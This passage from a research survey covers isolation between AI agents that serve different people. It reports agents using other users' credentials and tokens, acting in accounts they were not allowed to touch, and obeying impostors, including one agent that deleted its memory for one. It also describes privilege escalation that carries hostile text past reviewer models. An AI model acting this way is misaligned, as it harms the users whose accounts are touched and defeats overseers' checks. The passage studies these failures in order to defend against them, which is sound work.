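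This could happen without the sandbox failing, because the sandbox made Codex's own settings read-only but left the rest of the project writable, including other agents' settings. An edit to those settings would take effect when the other agent next started, and that agent might then run with wider access than the one that made the edit.

Stopping agents from editing their own settings leaves every path between agents open, and these paths multiply as they did with AgentCore's memory stores. If five agents share a writable project, each can edit the settings of the other four, which makes 20 paths.

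Both researchers tested agents that one person might use together and began with hostile text. Their results show what the tools allowed, not how often such changes occur in practice. If one agent worked for Alice and the other for Bob, the gap would be the same, but Alice's agent could then remove limits Bob had chosen.

Vendors have mostly responded by protecting particular folders. According to Anthropic, Claude Code never automatically approves writes to a list of protected locations, except in a mode that skips permission prompts and in some planning sessions where that mode is available. In its warning about this mode, Anthropic names only locations that belong to Claude Code, code editors and version control tools. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a standard profile that keeps Codex's settings folder in the project read-only unless the user overrides it. Users can also deny access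 to chosen files inside a writable folder, which could protect another agent's settings, but only if the user thinks to include them.

Both products also let an administrator manage security settings centrally, outside the project, so that nothing in the project can override them. Kaplan notes that someone must set this up correctly for every agent, and that neither product enabled such restrictions by default. Willison's conclusion was to run coding agents in a locked-down container. This protects the rest of the computer, but two agents inside the same container can still edit each other's settings if both can write to the project.

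### Contamination without an attacker

Agents can also mislead each other even when everyone behaves reasonably. Yang, Li and colleagues give the example of an assistant that answers questions about patient records and keeps one memory for all its users. One user asks how many patients there were last year, explaining that "last year" means the past 12 months. The assistant correctly answers two and saves the definition. Another user, who means the calendar year, then asks the same question and also gets two, although the right answer is zero. The assistant had saved the definition without recording that it applied only to the first user's question.

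They call this unintentional cross-user contamination. To measure it, they wrote 34 conventions, each sensible for the user who introduces it. Twenty-five concerned two clinical databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, which the agent queries by writing code. Its memory holds earlier questions and the code that answered them. The other nine concerned a simulated Slack workspace, where the agent sees everyone's conversation history. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, had got right without the convention, and ran each pair three times.

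They also tested a remedy in which a language model rewrote each interaction before the system saved it, keeping the reusable content and removing personal conventions. If the model couldn't separate the two, the system saved nothing. The table gives the percentage of later runs that the convention changed, first without this cleaning and then with it.

| Data | Meaning of a term | Handling of data | Procedure | Overall |
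|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59 → 28 | 69 → 47 | 44 → 41 | 60 → 41 |
| eICU | 89 → 63 | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 | 71 → 33 |
| Slack | 83 → 0 | 20 → 7 | 67 → 7 | 57 → 6 |

Cleaning almost solved the problem on Slack, where the memory consists of conversation. It worked less well on the databases because it removed conventions from the text of a memory but not from the code saved with it, which the agent then copied as a template for the new question. A more careful cleaner might find a rounding rule, since it sits in one place in the code, but a procedure can shape the whole program, including the order in which it combines tables, so there may be no single line to remove.

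Many of the errors would be hard for a user to notice. Without cleaning, 98% of the failures on eICU were wrong answers, and the agent returned no answer in only 2%. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated structure, altered code broke more often, and 41% of failures produced no answer, which at least alerts the user to a problem.

The rates of 57% to 71% don't apply to ordinary use. The team designed the conventions to cause errors and matched them with related tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might more often ask what "last year" means. It would still have difficulty recognising that a definition belongs to somebody else if the store doesn't record whose it is.

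In these experiments one agent served every user. Two agents that retrieve from one store face the same problem, as do agents that can access each other's separate stores, as AgentCore's default roles allow. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest labelling entries with their user, task and scope, rechecking entries before reusing them for another user, and writing fresh code instead of copying old solutions. They did not test these measures.

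### What agents gain from each other's experience

Keeping every user's memory separate would prevent this contamination, but it would also discard useful knowledge. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. In their system, ShareMem, agents pool their experience of how to do a kind of task and which preferences to look up along the way, while each user's preferences stay in that user's own store. A method for organising code might pass from Alice's agent to Bob's, but Bob's agent would look up Bob's own rule for naming files.

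Shared experience raised the proportion of steps that agents got right on a website navigation test by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, compared with agents that had only their own user's experience. All four models tested improved. The gains were largest where an agent had little relevant experience of its own.

The team also tried pooling preferences. The agent received other users' preferences as hints without authority, labelled with their source, and the system reserved space for the current user's own preferences. The table shows the results, on a scale from 0 to 100, for MemoryCode, a test of whether a model follows coding instructions from earlier sessions.

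| Model | Own preferences only | Own preferences and experience | Everyone's preferences and experience | Own preferences, everyone's experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 59.8 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 77.5 | 78.4 | 77.2 | 78.5 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 56.9 | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.1 | 68.1 | 63.0 | 69.0 |

All four models did worse when everything was pooled than when only experience was pooled. Gemma scored almost seven points lower with everything pooled than with only the user's own preferences. Hu and colleagues identify interference from other users' preferences as a limit on useful sharing. For example, an agent can do competent work but follow a colleague's naming rule instead of the one its own user asked for.

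On a test involving deliveries, shops and travel, however, three of the four models had a higher average success rate with everything pooled than with the user's own preferences alone, although ShareMem beat both arrangements on all four. The MemoryCode scores also come from three sets of only 20 dialogues, so small differences, such as those in DeepSeek's scores, are weak evidence.

Still, labelling the pooled preferences did not prevent the loss for Gemma. Recording where an entry came from may therefore not be enough unless the software also uses that record to withhold entries that don't apply, as an ownership filter does.

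### How forwarded text gains authority

Labels can also become wrong as text passes between agents. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives text more or less authority according to its source. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, ranks highest, followed by the user's messages. The model should treat material that arrives through a tool, such as the contents of a file, as information rather than instructions. A note that Alice's agent left in a folder should therefore reach Bob's agent with the lowest level of authority.

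He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, found that runtimes often raise this level by accident. They write the hierarchy as

tool < user < system.

Instruction privilege escalation occurs whenever the runtime, in building a later prompt, gives a piece of text *c* a higher privilege level, *P′*(*c*), than the level *P*(*c*) at which it first entered an agent.

The clearest case is delegation, in which an agent hands part of its job to a helper agent. The first agent writes a description of the task, which may repeat something it read in a file, and the runtime gives this description to the helper as a message from the user. The helper's model then applies the hierarchy correctly to a message with a false label. Saved goals and scheduled tasks can cause the same change, because the runtime later presents text that the agent wrote as the user's request.

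The team tested six coding-agent runtimes with 13 harmful objectives, including stealing secrets and deleting a database. When the runtimes had unrestricted permissions, the team achieved all 13 objectives on all six. Three of the runtimes could have a second model review risky actions, and the team still achieved all 13 with this review switched on. Earlier techniques, which left the hostile text at the tool level, mostly failed on the same objectives and never got past the review.

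In one comparison, the same model refused a harmful request it read in a file but carried it out when the request came through delegation. The reviewing model recognised the action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had not approved anything, but the reviewer relied on the same false label as the helper, so both safeguards failed.

The 13 out of 13 result overstates the reliability of a single attempt, because the team allowed up to ten attempts per objective. The success rate per attempt through delegation ranged from 31.7% to 100%, depending on the runtime and its permissions. Getting the text promoted was the hard part. Once it was promoted, the helper followed the text's instructions in 97.3% of cases on average.

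These experiments used one user's agents and hostile text in a project, but text can lose its origin even when it isn't hostile. If Bob's agent reads in a shared folder that Alice's team skips a certain check, and passes this on to a helper, the helper may treat it as Bob's decision. To prevent this, the runtime would have to keep the original label on the text each time it builds a new prompt.

### How hearsay becomes fact

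Summaries also lose information about origin. Agents condense old notes because a model can process only so much text at once, and they can easily drop qualifications. Suppose Alice's agent writes, "The test database may be out of date; Bob's agent disagrees," and a summary shortens this to "The test database is out of date." An agent that later reads the summary has no reason to suspect a dispute and may replace a good database.

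The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists ways that one agent's unsafe state spreads to others. In one, a disputed memory becomes a shared fact. In another, a coordinating agent treats another agent's uncertain output as verified. Repetition makes this worse, because if three agents copy the same summary into their notes, the copies may look like three independent sources to a fourth.

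An experiment on hostile language suggests why such errors are hard to filter out afterwards. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 matched pairs of online discussions. The first agent to reply was hostile in one version of each pair and constructive in the other. Later agents had the same neutral instructions in both versions, and in one part of the study they relied on a running summary of the discussion. A standard classifier scored text for toxicity from 0 to 1 and flagged scores of 0.5 or higher.

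The summaries of hostile discussions stayed below the threshold, since they left out the insults. Yet the agents that used them wrote more toxic replies than the agents that used summaries of constructive discussions. The summaries had kept the sense of a quarrel. Wang and colleagues call this memory laundering and measure it as

gap = (average toxicity of replies after a hostile start) − (average toxicity after a neutral start),

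counting only replies that followed a summary the classifier had passed as clean. Removing toxic material before the agent summarised it greatly reduced the gap, but cleaning the finished summary could leave the influence in place.

The study concerned tone, not false statements, and its main experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. It does not show how often summaries turn doubts into facts. As in the database experiments, a check on the stored text missed an influence that the text still carried. That influence was in the framing of a summary in this study and in accompanying code in the database experiments. In both cases it would be better to examine the original interaction, while the evidence of where each claim came from still exists.

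Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, describe how such records gain authority over time. A summary from months ago can override newer evidence just because it matches a search better. They propose rules for stored state throughout its life: its authority and scope should not grow as it passes through the system, its provenance (the record of where it came from and how it has changed) should survive, and someone should be able to trace and undo its effects. The last rule is demanding because if a false note has led Bob's agent to write three summaries and change a program, deleting the note repairs none of them. The 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified focused more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or repairing it.

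Some evidence suggests that unsafe habits spread this way outside narrow benchmarks. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* reports on a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that had lasting memory, email, chat and file access. Its eleven case studies include unsafe practices passing between agents. Some of the researchers were trying to cause trouble, so the exercise shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

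### A sensible convention in a shared folder

Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents work on the same software and can both write to its folder. Alice's agent leaves a note there asking everyone to run the tests before deploying, and Bob's agent reads it and starts doing so. It would be odd to call this leakage, even though the note changed how Bob's agent behaves and Bob never mentioned tests.

An obvious objection to treating influence as a security problem is that shared files, such as project guidelines, are meant to influence their readers. If Bob lets Alice's agent write to the folder, he has arguably accepted that his own agent will act on what it finds there.

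Experiments partly support the objection. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents tasks in small simulated worlds that they could complete together only by using each other's results. They succeeded in 49 of 50 worlds in one condition and 47 of 50 in another when they shared a store, but never when they had private stores that looked the same to them. Blocking all influence between the agents would have made these tasks impossible. Yang, Li and colleagues likewise say they do not aim to eliminate every transfer between users.

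The objection proves less than it seems to, because permission to write in a folder is only one pair of resource and action in *G*, the set of things that Alice's agent may do, and does not add Bob's other permissions to that set. By sharing the folder, Bob has consented to common rules for the work inside it, but he has not agreed to let Alice's agent edit his own agent's settings and so decide when that agent must ask for approval.

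Scope matters as well as consent. The rule about tests belongs to this project. If Bob's agent saves it as a general preference and applies it to another client's work, the agent goes beyond what Bob agreed to, even if the rule does no harm there. The definition of "last year" failed in the same way, because it was correct for one question but not as a rule for everyone.

Nobody can check consent or scope without provenance. If the note turns up in Bob's agent's memory as "Bob wants tests before every deployment", Bob can't tell that it came from Alice's agent, and his agent can't tell that he never said it. Provenance alone doesn't show whether a convention is an intrusion, because a signed one may be an intrusion and Bob may accept one with no recorded author.

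The writer's intention is a poor test of influence, because the receiving agent is in much the same position whether or not the writer meant to influence it. In the coordination experiments, agents whose tasks depended on one another wrote to the store about equally often whether or not others could read it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote in 50 of 50 worlds in both arrangements when its instructions included one particular clause. This looks like an agent keeping notes for itself, but the notes still influenced others. Some agents do intend to influence others, as in a study summarised by Lin and colleagues where agents with misaligned goals passed them to later agents through shared files.

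Bob's agent also shouldn't follow a convention just because it is sensible. The tests might run for hours on a cloud account that Bob pays for. Alice could reasonably recommend them, but spending Bob's money is his decision. A workable default would let shared notes guide how agents work in the shared folder, but require Bob's own instruction for anything that changes his agent's permissions, commits his resources or affects other projects. Some cases will be borderline, since running a test is both a way of working and an expense. Bob can settle many of them in advance by saying which files his agent should treat as rules and how much it may spend following them.

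An operator could also log each time one agent reads an entry that another wrote. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* recommends this as a low-overhead monitoring signal, provided that the log leaves out agents rereading their own entries. In the example, the log would show that Bob's agent had read the note about tests, but not whether the note caused the change in behaviour or whether Bob minded.

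## Acting with another principal's credentials or name

An agent impersonates another principal when a service, a person or another agent attributes its actions to that principal. This is a loss of authenticity because the wrong name is attached to the action. For example, if Alice's agent deploys software with Bob's token, Bob may have to answer for the result, whereas the agent reading Bob's notes would be a loss of confidentiality.

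Impersonation can be deliberate, as when a person or agent writes to Bob's agent under Bob's name. It can also be a mistake, as when Alice's agent finds Bob's password in a shared store, treats it as Alice's and logs in. Alice's and Bob's agents may also share a credential with everyone's permission. The service then can't tell the two agents apart, so the principals can't find out which agent did what. This is a problem even if leakage (*E* − *G*) is zero, as it may be when Alice and Bob have each granted their agents all the access the credential provides.

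### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case of a program misusing its permissions by mistake. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language, which it stored in its own folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to the files there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

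The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer who ran it. It needed Tymshare's authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output. But it did not specify which authority it was using when it asked to open a file, so either was sufficient.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could not refuse all files outside the customer's folder, since customers had good reasons to name them. A list of forbidden files would need a new entry whenever Tymshare created another sensitive file. The company added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, the unforgeable ticket described earlier. The customer would hand the compiler a ticket that both identified the output file and permitted writing to it. The customer would have had no ticket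 for the billing file, and so could not have directed the compiler to write to it.

A thief uses a stolen credential directly, whereas a confused deputy uses its own authority at someone else's request. The Tymshare customer never obtained permission to write to the billing file, and the compiler used only permission it legitimately held. Hiding passwords better or changing them more often would not have prevented the incident. A customer who typed the file's name by accident would have done the same damage.

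Hardy also points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. An assistant that takes requests from several people can become a confused deputy in the same way when someone connects it to another account.

### From exposure to a changed account

An agent with a shared memory store can also hold authority from several people. *Whose Credential Is It?*, published in October 2026, tested how agents use that authority. The experiments ran in AppWorld, a simulation in which 99 fictional users have accounts with apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. There was no attacker. A user requested a task, and the agent received notes from earlier sessions, which might include another user's working password. The agent was supposed to use a stored password only if it belonged to the requester. Otherwise it could get the requester's own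 password from AppWorld.

The study distinguishes three events. Exposure (E) means that another user's credential enters the agent's prompt. Behaviour (B) means that the agent acts in that user's account, using the session token that the app issues after a login. State change (S) means that the account is different afterwards. (These letters stand for events here, not for the sets and stores of earlier sections.) The probability of harm is then

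Pr[S] = Pr[E] × Pr[B | E] × Pr[S | B].

The formula depends on two assumptions. An agent can enter another user's account only with a credential from its prompt, so B never happens without E. The victim's data can change only through the victim's own session, so S never happens without B. The three events therefore form a chain, like the stages of disclosure described earlier. The team checked both assumptions. None of 500 runs without memory entered another user's account, and none of 675 runs without a foreign credential changed another user's account. In a service where users can share files or send each other messages, the second assumption would fail, and the formula would cover only harm from using the wrong account.

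Exposure depends on the store and the search method, behaviour depends on the model and the wording of the notes, and state change depends on the task and the wording. Measuring only exposure amounts to assuming that agents use every foreign credential they receive.

That assumption was badly wrong for ordinary retrieval. The store held 763 logins, and in the main configuration the search returned another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required. Yet DeepSeek Flash acted in another user's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 runs with the second kind of note. When a language model wrote the notes, neither agent misused a credential in 60 runs, although the retrieved notes included another user's password in 57 of them.

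### A stress test with one wrong password

The team then looked for conditions that would make agents use the wrong credential. They gave each agent accurate notes on the requester's logins, but for one app they replaced the requester's credential with another user's. The table shows in how many of 35 runs each model acted in the other user's account. A "record" lists the username and password under a heading labeling them as credentials from "my previous sessions". A "session note" describes the earlier login in a sentence.

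| Wording of the memory | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record, no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Record, owner in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| The same, with a warning that some sessions were for other users | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Session note, no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
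| Session note, owner named in the sentence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an unlabelled record, the misuse rate was 80% to 94%, and the victim's account changed in 4 to 15 of the 35 runs. For Sonnet 5, exposure was certain by design. The model entered the wrong account in 31 of 35 runs and changed it in 15 of those 31. The formula multiplies these three rates to give 1 × 31/35 × 15/31 = 15/35, or about 43%.

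The team chose a high-risk arrangement, in which the requester's own credential was missing and a single replacement looked like the requester's, so these figures don't estimate how often misuse happens in deployed systems. When they restored the missing credential alongside the foreign one, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and to none for Sonnet. Offering three foreign credentials instead of one reduced it to 10 runs for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet.

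Still, a designer could create similar conditions by accident. For 79.5% of the required apps, every note the search returned from the shared store belonged to somebody else. When the team kept only the best match and worded it as the user's own record, DeepSeek misused it in 34 to 36 of 60 runs. Returning fewer notes is an ordinary way to save money, but here it also removed competing entries that might have made the agent less likely to use the record.

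### Why the owner's name matters

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether each note names the account's owner. Combined with runs on an earlier set of tasks, they give 305 pairs of runs. Misuse occurred in 92 runs without the owner's name and in 1 run with it.

To test whether the agents were just comparing the owner's name with an email address, the team ran 35 tasks in which the usernames were phone numbers. DeepSeek and Sonnet each used the wrong credential in 17 runs when the records didn't name the owners, and in none when they did. A general instruction worked less well than naming the owner. When told to use a stored credential only if it belonged to the requester, DeepSeek still misused records without owners' names in 13 of 35 runs, and Sonnet in 25.

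Including owners' names in session notes modestly reduced task completion. When these notes held only the requester's own credentials, three models completed three to five fewer tasks out of 35 than they did with no memory.

The protection also depends on the name being right. When the notes wrongly named the requester as the owner of every credential, DeepSeek and Sonnet used another user's credential in 13 and 19 of 35 runs. When the format put the owner at the start of each record, they did so in 32 and 30 runs, about as often as with no name at all. *Whose Credential Is It?* concludes that the owner's name should come from an authenticated session, because the session identifies the user the agent is serving. Working out the owner afterwards is unreliable. A language model given a list of users identified the owners of 69% of the unnamed notes, but none when the usernames were phone numbers.

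An owner tag is only text, so a model may ignore it even when it names the right owner. In one run, DeepSeek had a record tagged as belonging to another user. It bought the earbuds its own user had asked for, but charged them to the other user's saved card and had them sent to the other user's saved address. The run passed all nine tests in AppWorld's official check.

Twenty-nine runs passed the official check while using another user's token, so a developer who measured only task success would have counted them all as good results. Of the 28 with surviving detailed traces, 19 changed the victim's account. The agents seldom caught the error themselves. In an earlier set of runs, DeepSeek looked at the account's profile after 12 of 98 logins as the wrong user, and Sonnet after 5 of 116. The figures for changed accounts also understate the harm, because most misuse of Gmail was reading the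 victim's mail, which leaves no change to detect.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one simulation, which mostly used notes written from templates. A smaller test used a simulated shop whose customer-service agent had to authenticate customers before acting. The memory search returned another customer's record in 86 of 115 tasks, but the agent accessed other customers' data no more often than it did without memory. This suggests that a check by the service can stop a mistaken agent, although the test was too limited to show that shared memory is safe in that setting.

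### One credential, two suspects

In AppWorld, every call carried one user's token, and the researchers knew which agent had made it. An operator whose agents share a credential does not know which agent made a given call.

Say that Alice's and Bob's agents use the same key to manage a website, and one of them deletes it. The hosting company's log shows the key, the time and the deletion. Let *A* and *B* be the hypotheses that Alice's or Bob's agent did it. Bayes' rule gives

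P(*A* | log) / P(*B* | log) = [P(log | *A*) / P(log | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)].

If nothing in the log depends on which agent made the call, the log is equally likely under both hypotheses. The ratio in the first bracket is then 1, and investigators should suspect each agent exactly as much as they did before reading the log. Other evidence, such as the agents' transcripts or network addresses, might help. But agents on one machine often have the same address, and agents under one account may be able to edit each other's transcripts.

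*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) notes that when an agent borrows a person's credential, every later log will attribute the agent's actions to that person. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), services often log agents' calls this way. If the key is in Alice's name, she may get the blame for something Bob's agent did.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. It cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The paper infers that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this form of accountability. That is too pessimistic, because the other 72% includes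 any organisation that can trace actions in most of its systems but not all.

Sharing a token makes it hard to revoke one agent's access, just as it makes it hard to tell which agent is to blame. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for agents, gives the example of an employee whose laptop is stolen. The company cancels that employee's token, and everybody else keeps working. If two agents share a token, cancelling it stops both, while leaving it active lets the agent that caused the trouble continue. Issuing a new shared token restores access for both, including that agent.

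The paper also proposes that agents sign their actions cryptographically, so that investigators can trace each signature to a human principal. Each agent needs its own key for this, because a valid signature proves which key signed an action, but not which holder of a shared key used it. This is one reason for the separate identities discussed later.

The model provider's logs could sometimes show which agent acted. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes using distinctive markers, called canaries, to link an agent's observed behaviour to those logs, so that an authorised investigator could identify the session and account behind it. This could distinguish Alice's agent from Bob's if they shared a website key but had different accounts with the provider.

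### Moltbook's exposed keys

Exposed credentials can also let someone else act as an agent. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gave each registered agent a token for posting and sending messages. *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's whole database. The database held 1.5 million agent tokens, and anyone who copied one could act as that agent.

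Moltbook's public web pages contained a database key. This is normal for the type of database it used, provided that access rules limit which records each visitor can reach, but Moltbook had not set those rules. Wiz contacted the site's maintainer late on 31 January 2026, and the maintainer finished the repairs a little over three hours later. The first repair protected the tokens, but a stranger could still edit an agent's posts without its token, which Wiz confirmed by altering a post.

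Wiz does not report that anyone else impersonated an agent, but the account name on a post from before the repairs is poor evidence of who wrote it. The damage could also spread to other services, because the same database held private messages in which some agents had sent each other OpenAI keys and other credentials.

Even with secure tokens, an identity on Moltbook would have revealed little about who or what was posting. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), that the site could not verify whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. A token could at most show that two posts came from the same account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* treats weak verification and poor key management as two parts of one problem, which made impersonation possible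 on a large scale.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* shows through a live exercise that impersonation doesn't require a token. Each agent had its own virtual machine and an owner who controlled its set-up. Other researchers could reach the agent by email or on Discord.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent, called Ash, noticed in their existing channel that the account's permanent ID had not changed, and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. Ash deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

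Putting the owner's permanent ID in Ash's standing instructions could have prevented this on Discord. Display names are weak identification because anyone can copy them, and the same is true of the names that agents chose for themselves on the message board discussed later. Shapira and colleagues warn that this fix is harder to apply when an agent works across several services, some of which may offer no stable ID.

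Agents often complied with non-owners who did not pretend to be the owner. Two other agents, Doug and Mira, carried out most non-owner requests that did not look harmful. Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. An agent called Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but disclosed it when asked for the email's contents. These agents were confused deputies in Hardy's sense, because they used their owners' access on behalf of researchers who never obtained the owners' mailbox passwords.

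The agents resisted some other attempts. One refused to forge the sender of an email. Jarvis would not alter a stored email for a non-owner, even though it shared storage with the mail server and could have done so. Doug and Mira rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. However, they checked the claim by asking the supposedly compromised Discord account, and an impostor would have given the same reassuring answer as the owner did.

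In a shared channel, an agent called Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself. It started posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to resolve the confusion.

Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one of them found the new-channel method. The agents Ash, Flux and Jarvis ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since surpassed both.

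### Would better models notice?

The AppWorld results give some support to the expectation that this problem will shrink as models improve, since a careful enough agent would notice that it was in somebody else's account. With session notes that named no owner, the two GPT-6 models used the wrong account far less often than the older GPT-5.4, and a tag at the end of a record stopped Grok 4.7 from doing so entirely.

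But the trend is uneven. Sonnet 5 largely ignored the same tag, and GPT-6 Sol had the highest misuse count of all seven models when the record was unlabelled. The only clue there was a mismatch between the username and the requester's details, and a username need not resemble anyone's name. A model can't reliably infer the owner when the record doesn't name one, and it is even less likely to do so when the record names the wrong one.

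An agent can also notice too late that a login belongs to someone else. With the unnamed session notes, GPT-6 Sol never acted in the other user's account, but in 19 of 35 runs it had already submitted that user's login name. A service that logs login attempts would have recorded these under that user's name.

An agent that recognises something as another person's property does not always leave it alone. Claudius Papirus's video *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter*, about the developer's report on that model, describes an internal test in which the model had to submit a code change but was not logged in. Instead of asking the user for credentials, it searched the system, found another person's access token and used it. This is a second-hand account of a single episode. In a separate test by the security company Aikido, reported in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026), the same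 model cancelled another fictional customer's gym reservation in two of ten runs. The booking service did not check whether the agent was allowed to cancel the reservation. Such a check would have stopped the cancellation whether or not the model noticed that the reservation was someone else's.

Better models can therefore reduce Pr[B | E], perhaps by a lot, especially if the memory names each owner. They can't help in the same way when two agents legitimately share a credential, because there is no wrong account to notice.

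## What sandboxes, containers and virtual machines separate

A model may misidentify whose data it is handling, and a runtime's checks may have bugs, so operators also put agents inside boundaries that the operating system or a hypervisor enforces whatever the model does. These boundaries range from a separate account to a separate virtual machine. They limit what an agent can do to the machine it runs on, and some also limit its network connections. But once an agent can contact an outside service, that service's checks determine what it can do there.

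### From accounts to virtual machines

With separate accounts, Alice's agent can't open Bob's files unless their permissions allow other accounts to. The two agents still share the kernel, the network connection, the temporary folder and usually the list of running programs. Each can also connect to services that the other runs on the machine, such as a database, unless the service requires a password. Separate accounts cause no noticeable delay, but they depend on every file having the right permissions, and the old Ubuntu default was too permissive.

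File permissions treat all programs under an account alike. Landlock, a Linux feature, and Seatbelt, its rough equivalent on macOS, instead attach rules to one program and everything it starts. The kernel then refuses access to anything the rules exclude, even if the account owns it. Under Landlock, a program can tighten its own rules but never loosen them. Bubblewrap, another Linux tool, gives a program its own view of the file system, containing only chosen folders. These tools can separate two agents under one account, but the agents still share the kernel and anything both are allowed to access.

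How much a sandbox helps depends on its rules. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, describes the local sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code. The sandbox uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap. The agent can write only inside its workspace and has no network access by default, but it can read files elsewhere. Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents run under one account with similar rules, and each agent's workspace holds its own principal's three resources. Each agent can still read the other principal's code, token and memory but can no longer change them. Leakage falls from six pairs to three, the same as for separate accounts with readable folders. The network rule also helps, because an agent that has read Bob's deployment token can't use it while its connections are blocked.

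A container combines several kernel features. Namespaces give it its own view of files, running programs and network interfaces, so Alice's agent doesn't see Bob's files. Other features cap its use of memory and processor time, and a filter called seccomp blocks kernel functions that its programs don't need. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate parallel AI agents* describes OpenShell, a product that adds Landlock rules, separate credentials for each container and a network policy that refuses connections by default. The containers all share one kernel, and a flaw in it could let an agent in one container reach another, so NVIDIA's statement that there is "no path from one container to another through privilege escalation" is too strong.

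gVisor reduces this risk by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's requests, handles most of them itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. An agent would usually have to get past gVisor before it could exploit a flaw underneath. The host's kernel is still shared, though, and interception slows some programs down.

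A virtual machine runs its own kernel on hardware that the hypervisor simulates. An agent that takes full control of that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor to reach the host or another virtual machine. The hypervisor and the physical hardware are still shared, including the processor caches that some side channels depend on, and so is anything the operator connects, such as a folder.

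Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues note in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) that the largest hosting companies typically use small virtual machines or gVisor. Much open-source agent software uses plain Docker containers because they are fast and compatible. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises against relying on a standard container alone as a strong boundary. It recommends at least a hypervisor, with containers inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

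This order ranks the boundaries by how hard they are to break, not by how much access they leave an agent. An agent under strict Landlock rules may have far less access than one in a virtual machine with an entire home folder shared into it.

### Three designs at one company

Anthropic's account is useful because it compares three of these boundaries in products with many users and reports what went wrong with them.

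| Product | Boundary | Files the agent can reach | Start-up | Must the user judge commands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when it runs code | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files for one session | A container | No |
| Claude Code | Seatbelt or bubblewrap on the user's computer | Reads widely, writes in its workspace | Very quick | Yes |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | A workspace the user selects, plus Claude's settings folder | A full virtual machine | No |

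The chat service, claude.ai, is the closest of the three to a machine shared by Alice and Bob, since it runs code for many customers. Anthropic says its main concern there was to protect its own infrastructure and to keep customers safe from one another. Little is left after a session for another agent to find, but claude.ai's agent can't work on a user's own files.

Claude Code at first asked for permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved nearly all of the requests and paid less attention as they piled up. The local sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox already confined. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. A program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a careless approval can let a command run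 unsandboxed.

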